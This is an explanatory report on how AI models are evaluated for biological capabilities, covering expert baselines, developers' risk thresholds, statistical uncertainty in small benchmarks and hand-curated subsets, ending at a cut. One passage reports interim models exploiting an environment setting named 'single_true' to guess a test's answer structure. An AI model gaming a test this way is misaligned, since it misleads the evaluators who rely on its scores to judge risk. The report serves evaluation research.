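SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with the Center for AI Safety. Each of its 322 questions describes a problem in a virology laboratory, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. To answer correctly, a model must select every true statement and no false ones. A model that guessed true or false at random for each statement would be right, on average, once in 16 attempts with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten.

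According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), 36 virologists averaged 22.1%, and the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. Anthropic compares its models with the average, while OpenAI uses 31%, an estimate of the 80th percentile. A model scoring 25% would therefore be above expert level for Anthropic but below it for OpenAI. Current models score far above both figures. An OpenAI pre-release model scored 52.0% when SecureBio tested it, higher than every expert who took the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro had already outscored every expert too.

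A percentile calculated from a small group is unreliable. OpenAI's threshold for TroubleshootingBench is the 80th percentile of only 12 scientists' scores, so it depends on the third- and fourth-best scores. Replacing one strong participant could move the threshold by several points.

Some evaluators use a consensus score instead, which counts the experts' most common answer to each question. This is usually a harder standard to beat. Suppose five experts answer a question with two options, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least three are right is

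0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² ≈ 0.84

so the group scores about 84% although its members average 70%. A model scoring 75% would beat the typical expert and lose to the consensus. OpenAI's figure for the open-answer version of ProtocolQA shows how easily readers can confuse the two. Its 2025 card for the gpt-oss models gave 54% as the consensus score of 19 scientists, but the Astra card calls 54% their 80th percentile.

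Comparisons between models and people also depend on time, tools and incentives. Anthropic uses a test from the company Dyno Therapeutics that involves designing RNA, a molecule similar to DNA. The human baseline comes from 57 people at the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology, who could spend two to three hours on the task. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (pieces of text), and Anthropic ran it eight times. The people had an incentive to find one excellent sequence, so Anthropic compares the best designs, even though the typical design separates recent models better. In another condition, the model had 24 hours and eight graded reports from earlier attempts. Anthropic does not compare those results with the human scores, because the people had no such reports.

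An expert baseline can also depend on which skills the experts have. *ABC-Bench* tests agents on programming laboratory robots, designing DNA fragments, and a biosecurity task about the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. Every agent beat the median expert on all three, but the tasks need both biology and software skills, so a good biologist who rarely writes code could score poorly. In three laboratory experiments, a robot running scripts by o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model, assembled DNA with the expected sequences. This is evidence that the model can write working robot scripts, but much weaker evidence about performance on the other two tasks.

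OpenAI asked reviewers how long a typical GeneBench-Pro problem would take an expert. They estimated 20 to 40 hours, which would cost $4,000 to $8,000 at $200 an hour, compared with several dollars for a model. These estimates indicate how much work a correct answer might save, but not how often experts would get the answer right.

### Usefulness and misuse

Anthropic reports its life-science scores in a section on beneficial uses, such as basic research and drug development. OpenAI similarly presents GeneBench-Pro as a measure of how much analysis models could take over from scientists. Customers can see from a low score on such a test where a model needs supervision.

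Developers can treat the same ability as useful or as a sign of risk. Anthropic counts protocol troubleshooting as a beneficial skill, while OpenAI uses it to judge whether a novice could get dangerous help from a model. Developers who test for misuse often use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which they have not trained to refuse, because refusals can hide a dangerous ability.

Refusals also affect how useful a model is to biologists. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and blocks some biology requests, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is for vetted users. Anthropic's life-science scores are for Mythos 5.1, so a biologist using Fable 5.1 may get less help than they would expect from those scores.

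### How OpenAI uses the scores

OpenAI has two thresholds for biological risk. A model reaches "High" if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process without human intervention.

For its High capability threshold, OpenAI assumes that one of the main obstacles for a novice is learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. It therefore chose four tests of those skills and left out tests on literature search, databases and figures. Its scores for GPT-6 Astra date from September 2026.

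| Test | Items | Threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open answers | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get a cautious upper estimate. This changes the result only for the tacit knowledge test, where Astra refused about 27% of the questions. If the refused questions were as hard as the rest, the model's true ability would be closer to

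63.3 / (100 − 26.7) ≈ 86%

which is also above the threshold. A reader who saw only the 63.3% would draw the wrong conclusion about the model's knowledge.

Astra passed three of the four thresholds. OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution, but says in the Astra card that laboratory studies may change this conclusion. The company took the same approach with an earlier product, *ChatGPT agent*, and acknowledged in its system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

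OpenAI may soon retire the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench because it thinks models have saturated or nearly saturated them. Although the adjusted score on TroubleshootingBench is only 63.5%, a better model might not score much higher, because many of the remaining questions may have debatable answers.

For Critical, OpenAI now uses four tests of biological prediction. In one, the model predicts which variants of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble properly, and in another it predicts how small changes affect a human protein. Astra scored below the threshold on all four, including 0.528 against 0.600 on the gene-therapy virus and 0.40 against 0.60 on the protein. OpenAI set three of the thresholds with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts and calls them preliminary. The scores are weak evidence about how far Astra is from being dangerous.

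OpenAI is also retiring two older tests. In one, the model had to find which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, and was not told that exactly one would. Some interim versions of the model inferred this from the name of a setting in the test environment, which contained "single_true". With that information, picking one protein at random scores about 20%, and the threshold was only 30%.

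### How Anthropic and Google use them

Anthropic also has two levels. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts who would be needed to make new ones.

For CB-1, Anthropic uses the VCT, two long virology planning tasks, and a test involving DNA-order screening. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the VCT, compared with an average of 22.1% for experts, and 0.81 and 0.87 on the planning tasks, where the threshold is 0.80. It fell well short of the threshold on the screening test, which Anthropic plans to drop because the results may not reflect whether a design would work biologically. Anthropic finds it hard to say confidently whether the model has reached CB-1, but applies the matching safeguards anyway. It gave a similar reason for strengthening its protections earlier,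 saying that better scores meant it could no longer confidently rule out the danger.

Developers change which tests they use over time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists more than ten tests for Claude Opus 4, including part of LAB-Bench. Anthropic does not include that part among the tests it describes for Mythos 5.1. The Future of Life Institute's list has no biological or chemical tests for DeepSeek R1, so a missing score may only mean that the developer did not report one.

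For CB-2, Anthropic relies on Dyno's RNA test and a test in which models predict whether variants of a gene-therapy virus assemble. Mythos 5.1 beat the 75th percentile of the human participants at designing RNA and predicting its function, and it passed the threshold on the virus test. Anthropic still decided that the model had not reached CB-2, mainly because experts who worked with it found few new ideas, overly optimistic plans, misreadings of the literature and poor judgement about technical detail. No expert rated its help as equal to that of a world-leading specialist.

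This judgement covers abilities that the automated tests miss, but outsiders cannot easily check it. Anthropic acknowledges that its confidence is modestly reduced because the experts mostly used an earlier helpful-only version, whose weaknesses may have been worse than the final model's.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows the same general approach. It commits the company to identifying the capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further protections, and to checking throughout the model's life whether it has reached them. The framework covers chemical and biological risks, among others, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

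Similar tests can lead to different verdicts because the companies set different thresholds. OpenAI and Anthropic both use a test from Dyno Therapeutics about the gene-therapy virus. To pass Anthropic's threshold, a model must beat a simple use of ESM-2, a public model trained on protein sequences, without any labelled examples. OpenAI gives its models 5,000 labelled examples and requires a score of 0.600. Astra's score of 0.528 misses OpenAI's threshold, although it is well above ESM-2's 0.288.

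## How far can a score on a small sample of questions be trusted?

A model that answers 45 of 50 questions correctly scores 90%, but its success rate on further questions of the same kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. With 7 of 14 correct, the range is about 27% to 73%. Either range would be wider if several questions shared a protocol or dataset. These ranges apply when the questions were chosen at random. If someone picked them by hand, the score can be biased in ways the ranges don't account for.

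### What the sample is meant to estimate

Suppose a benchmark has 200 protocol questions and an evaluator can run only 50, chosen at random. The evaluator may want to estimate the model's score on all 200, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy, or its performance on protocol questions in general, which NIST calls generalized accuracy. The score on the 50 is the natural estimate of both, but the uncertainty is different for each.

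If the model gets 45 of the 50 questions right, its score on all 200 must be between 22.5%, if it fails the other 150, and 97.5%, if it gets them all right. Running more questions narrows this range, and running all 200 leaves no sampling error in the benchmark score. The model's performance on protocol questions in general would still be uncertain.

NIST compared ways of calculating the uncertainty in benchmark scores, using results from 22 models on three general benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the usual formula gave valid ranges for a model's accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, but needlessly wide ranges for its accuracy on the benchmark's own questions. An evaluator therefore has to decide which of the two accuracies to estimate before choosing a formula.

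### The error from chance

The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's score and the true success rate. For n independent questions, of which the model gets a share p right, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A model that answers 45 of 50 questions correctly scores 90%, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50), or 4.2 percentage points. Evaluators usually go 1.96 standard errors either side of the score to get a 95% interval, which should contain the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. Here the interval runs from 82% to 98%. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

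This interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. The approximation is poor when there are few questions or the score is near 0% or 100%. If a model gets 14 of 14 questions right, the standard error of its score is zero, so the formula implies that the model could never fail.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how much this matters. They simulated 80,000 small benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions, with known true success rates, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which is nearly as easy to compute:

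(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula moves the centre of the interval towards 50% and never gives a limit below 0% or above 100%.

| Result | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 82% to 98% | 79% to 96% |
| 7 of 14 | 24% to 76% | 27% to 73% |
| 5 of 14 | 11% to 61% | 16% to 61% |
| 14 of 14 | 100% to 100% | 78% to 100% |

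Claude Opus 4.6 has the best cloning score on the LABBench2 leaderboard, with 5 of 14 questions correct (35.7%). With so few questions, its true rate on similar cloning tasks could be one in six or three in five.

Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval, calculated by treating every success rate as equally likely and then updating on the results. For 45 of 50, it gives almost the same range as Wilson's formula. Their main simulation somewhat favours this method because it draws the true rates from the same flat distribution that the method assumes. But when they drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did at least as well as the usual ones.

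For rubric scores and other partial credit, the formula with p(1 − p) gives an upper limit on the standard error. Gemini 4 Argon's 52.3% on the 20 studies of BixBench3, for example, has a standard error of at most about 11 points. The actual figure depends on how much the model's results vary from study to study. Miller (2024) recommends using the measured spread of the question scores instead of the formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide from Anthropic.

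### Sampling from a fixed benchmark

When the target is the full benchmark, the evaluator can reduce the standard error by the finite-population correction. For n questions drawn from a total of N, the corrected figure is

SE × √((N − n) / (N − 1))

With 50 questions from 200, the correction factor is √(150/199), or about 0.87. This shrinks the error by only about 13%, reducing the margin either side of 90% from 8.3 points to 7.2. The correction would halve the error only if the sample included about three-quarters of the benchmark. It doesn't apply when the aim is to estimate performance on protocol questions in general.

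A random sample of a whole benchmark can also miss its small task families. A random sample of 200 of LABBench2's 1,912 items would contain one or two of the 14 cloning tasks on average, and would have about a one in five chance of containing none. An evaluator who cares about cloning has to sample that family separately, and with only 14 tasks might as well run them all.

### Questions that share a source

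The standard error formula assumes independent questions, so it overstates the evidence from several questions about one protocol. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of questions in each group, and r is the correlation between results in the same group. If r is 0, a model's results on two questions about the same protocol are no more alike than its results on any other two. If r is 1, a model gets all the questions in a group right or all of them wrong. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective number, which is how many independent questions would be equally informative.

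LABBench2's sequence family has 400 items from 20 templates, so the average number of items per template, m, is 20. If the correlation between items from the same template, r, is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, and the 400 items are equivalent to about 400 / 6.7, or 60, independent questions. The best score in the family, 44.2%, would have a margin of error of about 5 points with 400 independent questions, but about 13 points with 60.

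The next table applies the same r to four sets of biology questions, using the average group size for each.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Effective number if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LABBench2, sequences | 400 | 20 templates | 60 |
| BixBench | 296 | 53 analyses | 125 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 52 protocols | 98 |
| BenchBench-Protocol | 149 | 96 protocols | 128 |

The set with the most questions has the smallest effective number. The value of 0.3 for r is only an illustration, and r will differ between benchmarks. For the sequence items, an r of 0.1 would give an effective number of 138, and an r of 0.5 would give 38. Laurent and colleagues found that scores varied widely between templates, so r is unlikely to be close to zero for these items.

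Miller calculates the effect from the results, without assuming a value for r. In tests of Anthropic models on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was three times the usual one. It was 1.9 times as large on a set of mathematics problems, each given in several languages, but only 1.1 times as large on another reading test. Shared sources can therefore have a large effect or almost none, and an evaluator needs the result for each question to measure it.

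Miller's correction is less reliable when there are few groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the corrected intervals were still too narrow for small benchmarks. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave the right coverage, but it had an advantage because the simulated data followed the same model.

The design effect applies when the 20 templates are treated as a sample of all the sequence tasks a biologist might set, but not when the goal is to estimate the score on new variants of the same templates.

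### Comparing two models

Suppose two models answer the same 125 protocol questions. Model A gets 80 right (64%) and model B gets 70 (56%). If the evaluator treats these as two separate samples, the standard error of the 8-point gap is

√(SE_A² + SE_B²) ≈ 6.2 points

and the margin is about 12 points either way. The gap could easily be chance.

A paired comparison uses the fact that both models faced the same questions. Suppose that both were right on 66 questions and both were wrong on 41. These 107 questions can't show which model is better. On the other 18, A alone was right 14 times and B alone 4 times. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. The standard error of the gap falls to 3.3 points, because the evaluator can now subtract the part of the error that the models share:

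SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2c × SE_A × SE_B

where c is the correlation between the two models' results across the questions, about 0.7 in this example.

An evaluator can't work out c from the total scores. If A alone had been right on 40 questions and B alone on 30, the totals would not change, but the margin would be about 13 points and the evaluator could not tell the models apart. A reader who has only two percentages from two system cards therefore can't do this test. Miller recommends that developers publish the difference, its paired standard error and the correlation.

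Leaderboards also compare many models at once, which raises the chance of a false alarm. The nine models tested on BenchBench-Protocol form 36 pairs. If all nine were equally good and each pair were tested at a 5% false-alarm rate, we would still expect one or two "significant" differences. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired method to any number of models and any grouping of questions. Its application to six open models and 1,497 shared questions shows that claims about ranking need both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons.

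### Why more attempts do not replace more questions

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, the variation between a model's attempts at the same question, from data noise, the error that comes from having these questions and not others. An evaluator can reduce prediction noise by repeating the test, but data noise stays the same. If the model makes K attempts at each of n questions, the squared standard error is

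SE² = (V + W/K) / n

V measures how much the model's success rate varies between questions, and W measures how much its results vary between attempts at the same question. Adding questions reduces both terms, whereas adding attempts reduces only the second.

In one of Miller's examples, the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes V equal to 1/12 and W equal to 1/6. Two attempts per question then cut the squared standard error by a third, four cut it by half, and more attempts can never cut it by more than two-thirds. For a benchmark of 14 such tasks, the standard error falls from 13.4 points with one attempt per task to 7.7 points with infinitely many, which is the same standard error as one attempt at each of 42 tasks would give.

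Miller also gives a formula for the smallest gap between two models that a test is likely to detect. The next table applies it to the same example, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models' success rates, an 80% chance of detecting the gap and a 5% rate of false alarms. The first row is only rough, because the formula relies on the central limit theorem.

| Questions | Smallest gap, one attempt each | Smallest gap, ten attempts each |
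|---|---|---|
| 14 | 48 points | 26 points |
| 125 | 16 points | 9 points |
| 400 | 9 points | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 6 points | 3 points |

Testing a model ten times on each of 125 questions takes 1,250 attempts, more than the 1,000 needed to test it once on each of 1,000 questions, yet it can detect only larger differences in score. Biology benchmarks rarely have 1,000 independent questions, so repeated attempts may still be worthwhile when no more questions are available.

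Whether it is better to add questions or to repeat the same ones depends on the task. In NIST's tests, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems. On questions about small tables, the models were fairly consistent across attempts at each question, but their scores varied more between questions, so adding questions would help more. On questions about whether arguments are valid, the models were less consistent across attempts and their scores varied less between questions, so extra attempts would help more.

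Counting repeated attempts as separate questions makes a score look more precise than it is. GPT-6 Astra passed 27% of 500 attempts at the notebook tasks in BenchBench-Cloning, with ten attempts at each of 50 tasks. The margin of error would be about 4 percentage points for 500 independent questions and about 12 for 50. The correct margin is somewhere between the two and could be calculated from the results for each task.

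Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, to remove prediction noise. At the lowest setting, a model that had been right 60% of the time on a two-option question is always right, and one that had been right 40% of the time is always wrong. In Miller's example, this triples V, the part of the error that more attempts cannot reduce.

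Other errors do not average out over more questions or attempts, because they affect every answer. This happens when the judge is too strict or the prompt suits one model badly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. The correct figures would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as those reported.

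### Predicting a full score from a few questions

Running every question can be expensive, so several methods are designed to predict a new model's full score from a few questions, using older models' results on all of them. These methods always predict the score on the existing benchmark.

The anchor-points method groups questions that older models tended to get right or wrong together. It picks one question from the middle of each group, called the anchor, and gives it a weight equal to the group's share of the benchmark. Suppose 100 questions form groups of 60, 30 and 10. If a new model gets the anchors of the first two groups right and the third wrong, its predicted score is 90%. This works only if the new model also tends to get the questions in each group right or wrong together.

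Item response theory, which psychologists developed for tests of people, gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a. In its common two-parameter form, the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. With a = 1, a model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. A higher a makes the chance rise more steeply with ability, so the question separates weak models from strong ones more sharply. With a = 3, the same model's chance on the easier question rises to 95%.

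Researchers first estimate a and b for every question from older models' results. They then run the new model on a few questions, find the ability that best fits its answers, and use it to calculate the model's chance of answering each remaining question correctly. If the model gets 45 of 50 questions right and its average predicted chance on the other 150 is 82%, its predicted full score is (45 + 123) / 200, or 84%.

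Estimating a and b takes a lot of data. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) describes two well-known examples. The method tinyBenchmarks, which fits three abilities per language model instead of one, used results from 319 language models. The later metabench used more than 5,000 and kept less than 3% of the questions in a collection of general benchmarks. *metabench* argues that about 300 language models are probably too few to fit such a statistical model well.

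Regression on a random sample is simpler because nobody has to select informative questions beforehand. The evaluator picks 50 questions at random and looks up how each older model did on those 50 and on the full benchmark. The evaluator then fits a formula that predicts the full score from the 50 results, giving more weight to questions that predict it well.

### How well prediction works

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods for predicting a model's full benchmark score from its results on at most 50 questions. The comparison used 19 benchmarks, each with full results for more than 80 models. They covered general knowledge, mathematics, law, language and image recognition, and included a medical exam and graduate-level science questions, but no test of biology research. Each method was judged by how far its predictions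 were, on average, from the true full scores.

In the first experiment, Zhang and colleagues learned from a randomly chosen three-quarters of the models and predicted the scores of the rest. In the second, they learned from the weaker half of the models and predicted the scores of the top 30%. They repeated each experiment 100 times. The table gives the average error in percentage points for six of the methods.

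| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Anchor points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Item response theory | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Item response theory with anchor points | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random sample with AIPW correction | 3.3 | 4.0 |

For similar models, regression on a random sample cut the error by an average of 37% across the benchmarks. It beat more elaborate methods based on item response theory, which choose their questions carefully. Trying 10,000 random samples and keeping the best increased the reduction only to 42%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning how the sample relates to the full score matters much more than which questions are in it. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, had similarly found that random reference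 questions worked as well as the advanced selection methods they tried for predicting success on single questions. Their predictions got worse for questions unlike those in the training data.

For stronger models, the same regression was about three times as far off as the plain average, probably because it was fitted only to weak models and predicts poorly when a model's results fall outside their range. More questions hardly helped. With 200, the regression was still off by 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the plain average. This matters because evaluators most often test a new model when they expect it to be better than the old ones.

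The one method that still beat the plain average for stronger models was augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW). It starts from the score on the random sample and uses older models' results to correct for an unusually easy or hard draw:

estimate = sample score + ((N − n)/N) × (predicted score on untested questions − predicted score on tested questions)

Suppose a model scores 90% on 50 of 200 questions, and predictions based on older models average 88% on those 50 and 84% on the rest. The sample was a little easier than the other 75% of questions, so the estimate falls by 0.75 × 4 = 3 points, to 87%. If the older models are no guide to the new one, the correction will usually be small. This method, AIPW, beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but its average improvement for stronger models was only 12.6% with 50 questions and 2.3% with 200.

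Zhang and colleagues also state that a plain random sample with twice as many questions beats every other method, even for similar models. Their averages do not quite support this, since regression with 50 questions had an error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.3 for the plain average with 100. The statement holds for the stronger models, where the plain average with 100 questions had an error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 for AIPW with 50.

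### Newer methods

Several later methods are designed to depend less on older models. In Scales++, Bean and colleagues select questions by their content. A language model rates each question from 0 to 5 on 16 demands, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of a subject area, and the method picks a varied set. With 0.25% of the questions in a collection of six general benchmarks, it predicted full scores with an average error of 3.2 points. The method could suit a new biology benchmark on which few models have been tested. But broad ratings of reasoning and knowledge may not distinguish a primer problem from a cell-culture problem, so it would first need testing on biology questions.

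*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) uses older results to choose each next question, and corrects for that choice when calculating the interval. On two sets of benchmarks, this method needed up to five times fewer questions than a random sample to give equally narrow intervals. This is a much larger reduction than AIPW achieved, although the tests were different. The interval is guaranteed to be valid only as the number of questions grows, so the warning from Bowyer and colleagues about small samples may apply here too.

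*Beyond Scores* (2026) estimates many narrow abilities for a model instead of a single general one, and uses them to predict which new questions the model will get right. The predictions are scored by how often they give a question the model gets right a higher chance of success than one it gets wrong. Guessing would score 50%, and the averages across pairs of mathematics benchmarks were between 77% and 86%. It is less obvious how to divide laboratory troubleshooting into narrow abilities than mathematics, which has a fairly well-defined set of topics.

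Other researchers predict scores from results on whole datasets or benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model explain most of the differences in scores. They then predicted scores for 27 models, using only data from before each model's release and five of that model's own benchmark scores. The median error was 4.8 points. This is more encouraging for new models than Zhang and colleagues' result, but the method needs scores from five complete benchmarks.

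Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, test methods for choosing a few datasets that preserve the ranking of models. In time series classification, five of 112 datasets reproduced the full ranking almost exactly, but for recommender systems the methods were hardly better than random choice. Success in one field is therefore weak evidence that careful selection would work in biology.

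### What this means for small biology benchmarks

Prediction methods are designed for benchmarks with too many questions to run. They don't help with the problem many biology benchmarks have, which is too few questions to measure a model's success rate precisely. CloningQA, for example, has 14 tasks. Even if a method perfectly predicted that a model would score 50% on them, the model's success rate on similar cloning tasks could still be anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

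Most biology benchmarks also have results from too few models for these methods to estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination reliably. Koch and colleagues analysed failures on BixBench3 using results from 13 models, and BenchBench-Protocol was tested on nine. Experts' ratings may be a poor substitute, because NIST found only a weak relation between the difficulty that question writers assigned to GPQA-Diamond questions and their difficulty for models.

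An evaluator who has to save money on a larger biology benchmark is usually better off with a plain random sample and a Wilson interval. Augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW) is a reasonable addition if older models' results are available for each question, and it helps most when the sample is a small part of the benchmark. If the questions come in groups, the evaluator should draw many groups and take a few questions from each.

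The same principle applies to enlarging a benchmark. Suppose the builders of a sequence test with 400 items from 20 templates can add another 400, and r is 0.3. Adding 20 more variants of each template raises the effective number of items only from 60 to 63, and adding even more variants could never raise it past 67. Writing 20 new templates with 20 variants each takes more of a biologist's time, but it raises the effective number to 119, which nearly doubles the evidence about sequence work in general.

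New questions are also useful because old ones become less informative. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) tested 19 open models on 12 datasets of dated questions. Scores on older questions were worse at predicting performance on new ones. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the error in predicting the next month's score more than doubled as the evaluation's age rose from one month to twelve. Biology may change at a different rate, but new papers, database entries and laboratory kits keep changing the questions that biologists ask. A standard error calculated from last year's questions does not include the uncertainty this adds.

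## What happens to a score when the questions are chosen by hand?

Choosing questions by hand can change a score far more than chance does. In February 2026, four agents scored between 38.5% and 52.2% on BixBench, the set of questions about finished bioinformatics analyses. On a curated subset of 50 questions, the same agents scored between 61.3% and 88.7%. People curate for good reasons, such as removing wrong answers from the key or keeping a test difficult. But their choices can raise or lower a score, depending on their aim, and a standard error does not include this effect.

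### Removing faulty questions

Phylo, the company behind the agent Biomni Lab, made the subset after looking into why agents failed BixBench questions. Some failures showed a lack of knowledge, such as mixing up genes that had become more active with those that had become less active. Others came from flaws in the benchmark. One question did not make clear whether "benign" should include "likely benign", and some reference answers were wrong, for example because the analyst had used a different file from the one named in the question.

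Phylo sampled questions from the benchmark, removed some of the faulty ones, and reworded or corrected others with the help of several experts. It then ran the same four agents on the remaining 50 questions.

| Agent | Full BixBench | Curated 50 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomni Lab | 52.2% | 88.7% | 36.5 |
| Edison Analysis | 42.4% | 78.0% | 35.6 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 39.5% | 65.3% | 25.8 |
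| OpenAI Agents SDK (GPT-5.2) | 38.5% | 61.3% | 22.8 |

Phylo concluded that many of the original failures were due to the benchmark, not the agents. This is probably true, but the table cannot show how many, because it combines the effects of sampling, deleting and rewriting questions. The sampled questions may have been easier than average, and Phylo may also have deleted some that were hard but sound. The dataset card for *BixBench-Verified-50* records changes to 17 of the 50 questions. Those changes could add at most 34 points to an agent's score, if it failed all 17 questions before and passed them all afterwards. Biomni Lab and Edison Analysis gained more than that, so something else must have contributed, most likely the choice of which questions to keep.

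Rewriting a question can make it easier as well as fairer. Some of the changes name the tool or method behind the reference answer, which removes an ambiguity but also spares the agent a decision that a scientist would have to make. Phylo tried not to overcorrect, and left some questions vague where it thought a competent expert could fill in the details.

Scoring an agent at each stage can separate the effects. Suppose a curator draws 60 questions at random, deletes 10 and corrects 17 of the remaining 50. One agent's scores might be as follows.

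| Questions | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark, original form | | 52% |
| The 60 drawn, original form | 30 of 60 | 50% |
| The 50 kept, original form | 29 of 50 | 58% |
| The 50 kept, corrected form | 43 of 50 | 86% |

In this invented case, the draw lowered the score by 2 points, deletion raised it by 8, and correction raised it by 28. Phylo reported only the equivalent of the top and bottom rows. Running the four agents on the same 50 questions in their original form would show how much of the rise came from the corrections. For questions where only the answer key changed, Phylo could mark the old answers again.

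Phylo also has a commercial interest in the result, since its own agent, Biomni Lab, leads on both sets. Biomni Lab's lead over Claude Code grew from 12.7 points on the full benchmark to 23.4 on the curated set, but this could happen without bias, because removing impossible questions widens the gaps between agents. If 41% of the original questions were impossible for every agent, each agent's score on the full benchmark would be 59% of its score on the sound questions. Multiplying the curated scores by 0.59 gives 52%, 46%, 39% and 36%, all within four points of the actual full-benchmark scores. Removing sound questions that were too hard for all four agents would have the same effect, so the pattern does not show which kind Phylo removed.

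The way curators look for faults can also bias the score. If they start from the answers marked wrong, they will find errors in the key that lowered the agent's score but will miss errors that raised it. They can avoid this by checking every question before they see any agent's answers.

There is still a good case for using the subset. When an answer key is wrong, agents that answer correctly lose marks. Phylo's competitors also gained a lot from the curation, and the four agents' ranking did not change. Phylo published the 50 questions with a record of what it changed and why, so other researchers can dispute each decision. A developer who wants to learn from an agent's mistakes may find 50 checked questions more useful than several hundred unchecked ones.

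### How close is the subset to saturation?

Several companies have since reported scores of around 90%. K-Dense got 45 of the 50 questions right with its own agent. Mirror Physics' *Benchmarking Scientific Intelligence* gives 92.0% for an agent called Axon and describes the subset as saturated. *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50*, a preprint from April 2026, makes a similar claim in its title.

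These scores are not all comparable. Axon scored 92.0% on multiple choice with no option to decline, using a majority vote over five attempts, and 89.2% without the vote. The format can make a large difference. bio-xyz's *bio-benchmark* reports that another agent, on the same 50 questions, scored 71.3% with open answers, 85.1% on multiple choice with an option to decline, and 90.0% without that option. Mirror Physics complains that it is very unclear which of these measures other companies report.

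Some questions may still be faulty. On three questions, Axon gave the same "wrong" answer in all five attempts, and Mirror Physics blames the questions. One supplies a file of genetic variants produced with a setting for organisms that have two copies of each chromosome, but the data come from bacteria, which normally have one. The other two ask how essential certain genes are to cancer cells. In the data, a more negative number means that the cells depend more on the gene. Axon took more negative numbers to mean "more essential", but the answer key was based on the opposite reading. When Mirror Physics reworded all three questions, Axon answered them correctly.

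Phylo, however, counts misreading the direction of these essentiality scores as a real gap in agents' knowledge. The two companies therefore disagree about whether the agent or the question is at fault for the same kind of mistake. A curator has to decide such cases, and each decision is worth two percentage points on a 50-question test. One of K-Dense's five misses was an answer of 5.831 where the key had 5.81 and the marking required an exact match. Differences between high-scoring agents may depend more on the test's remaining faults and marking rules than on skill in biology.

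### The same questions before and after correction

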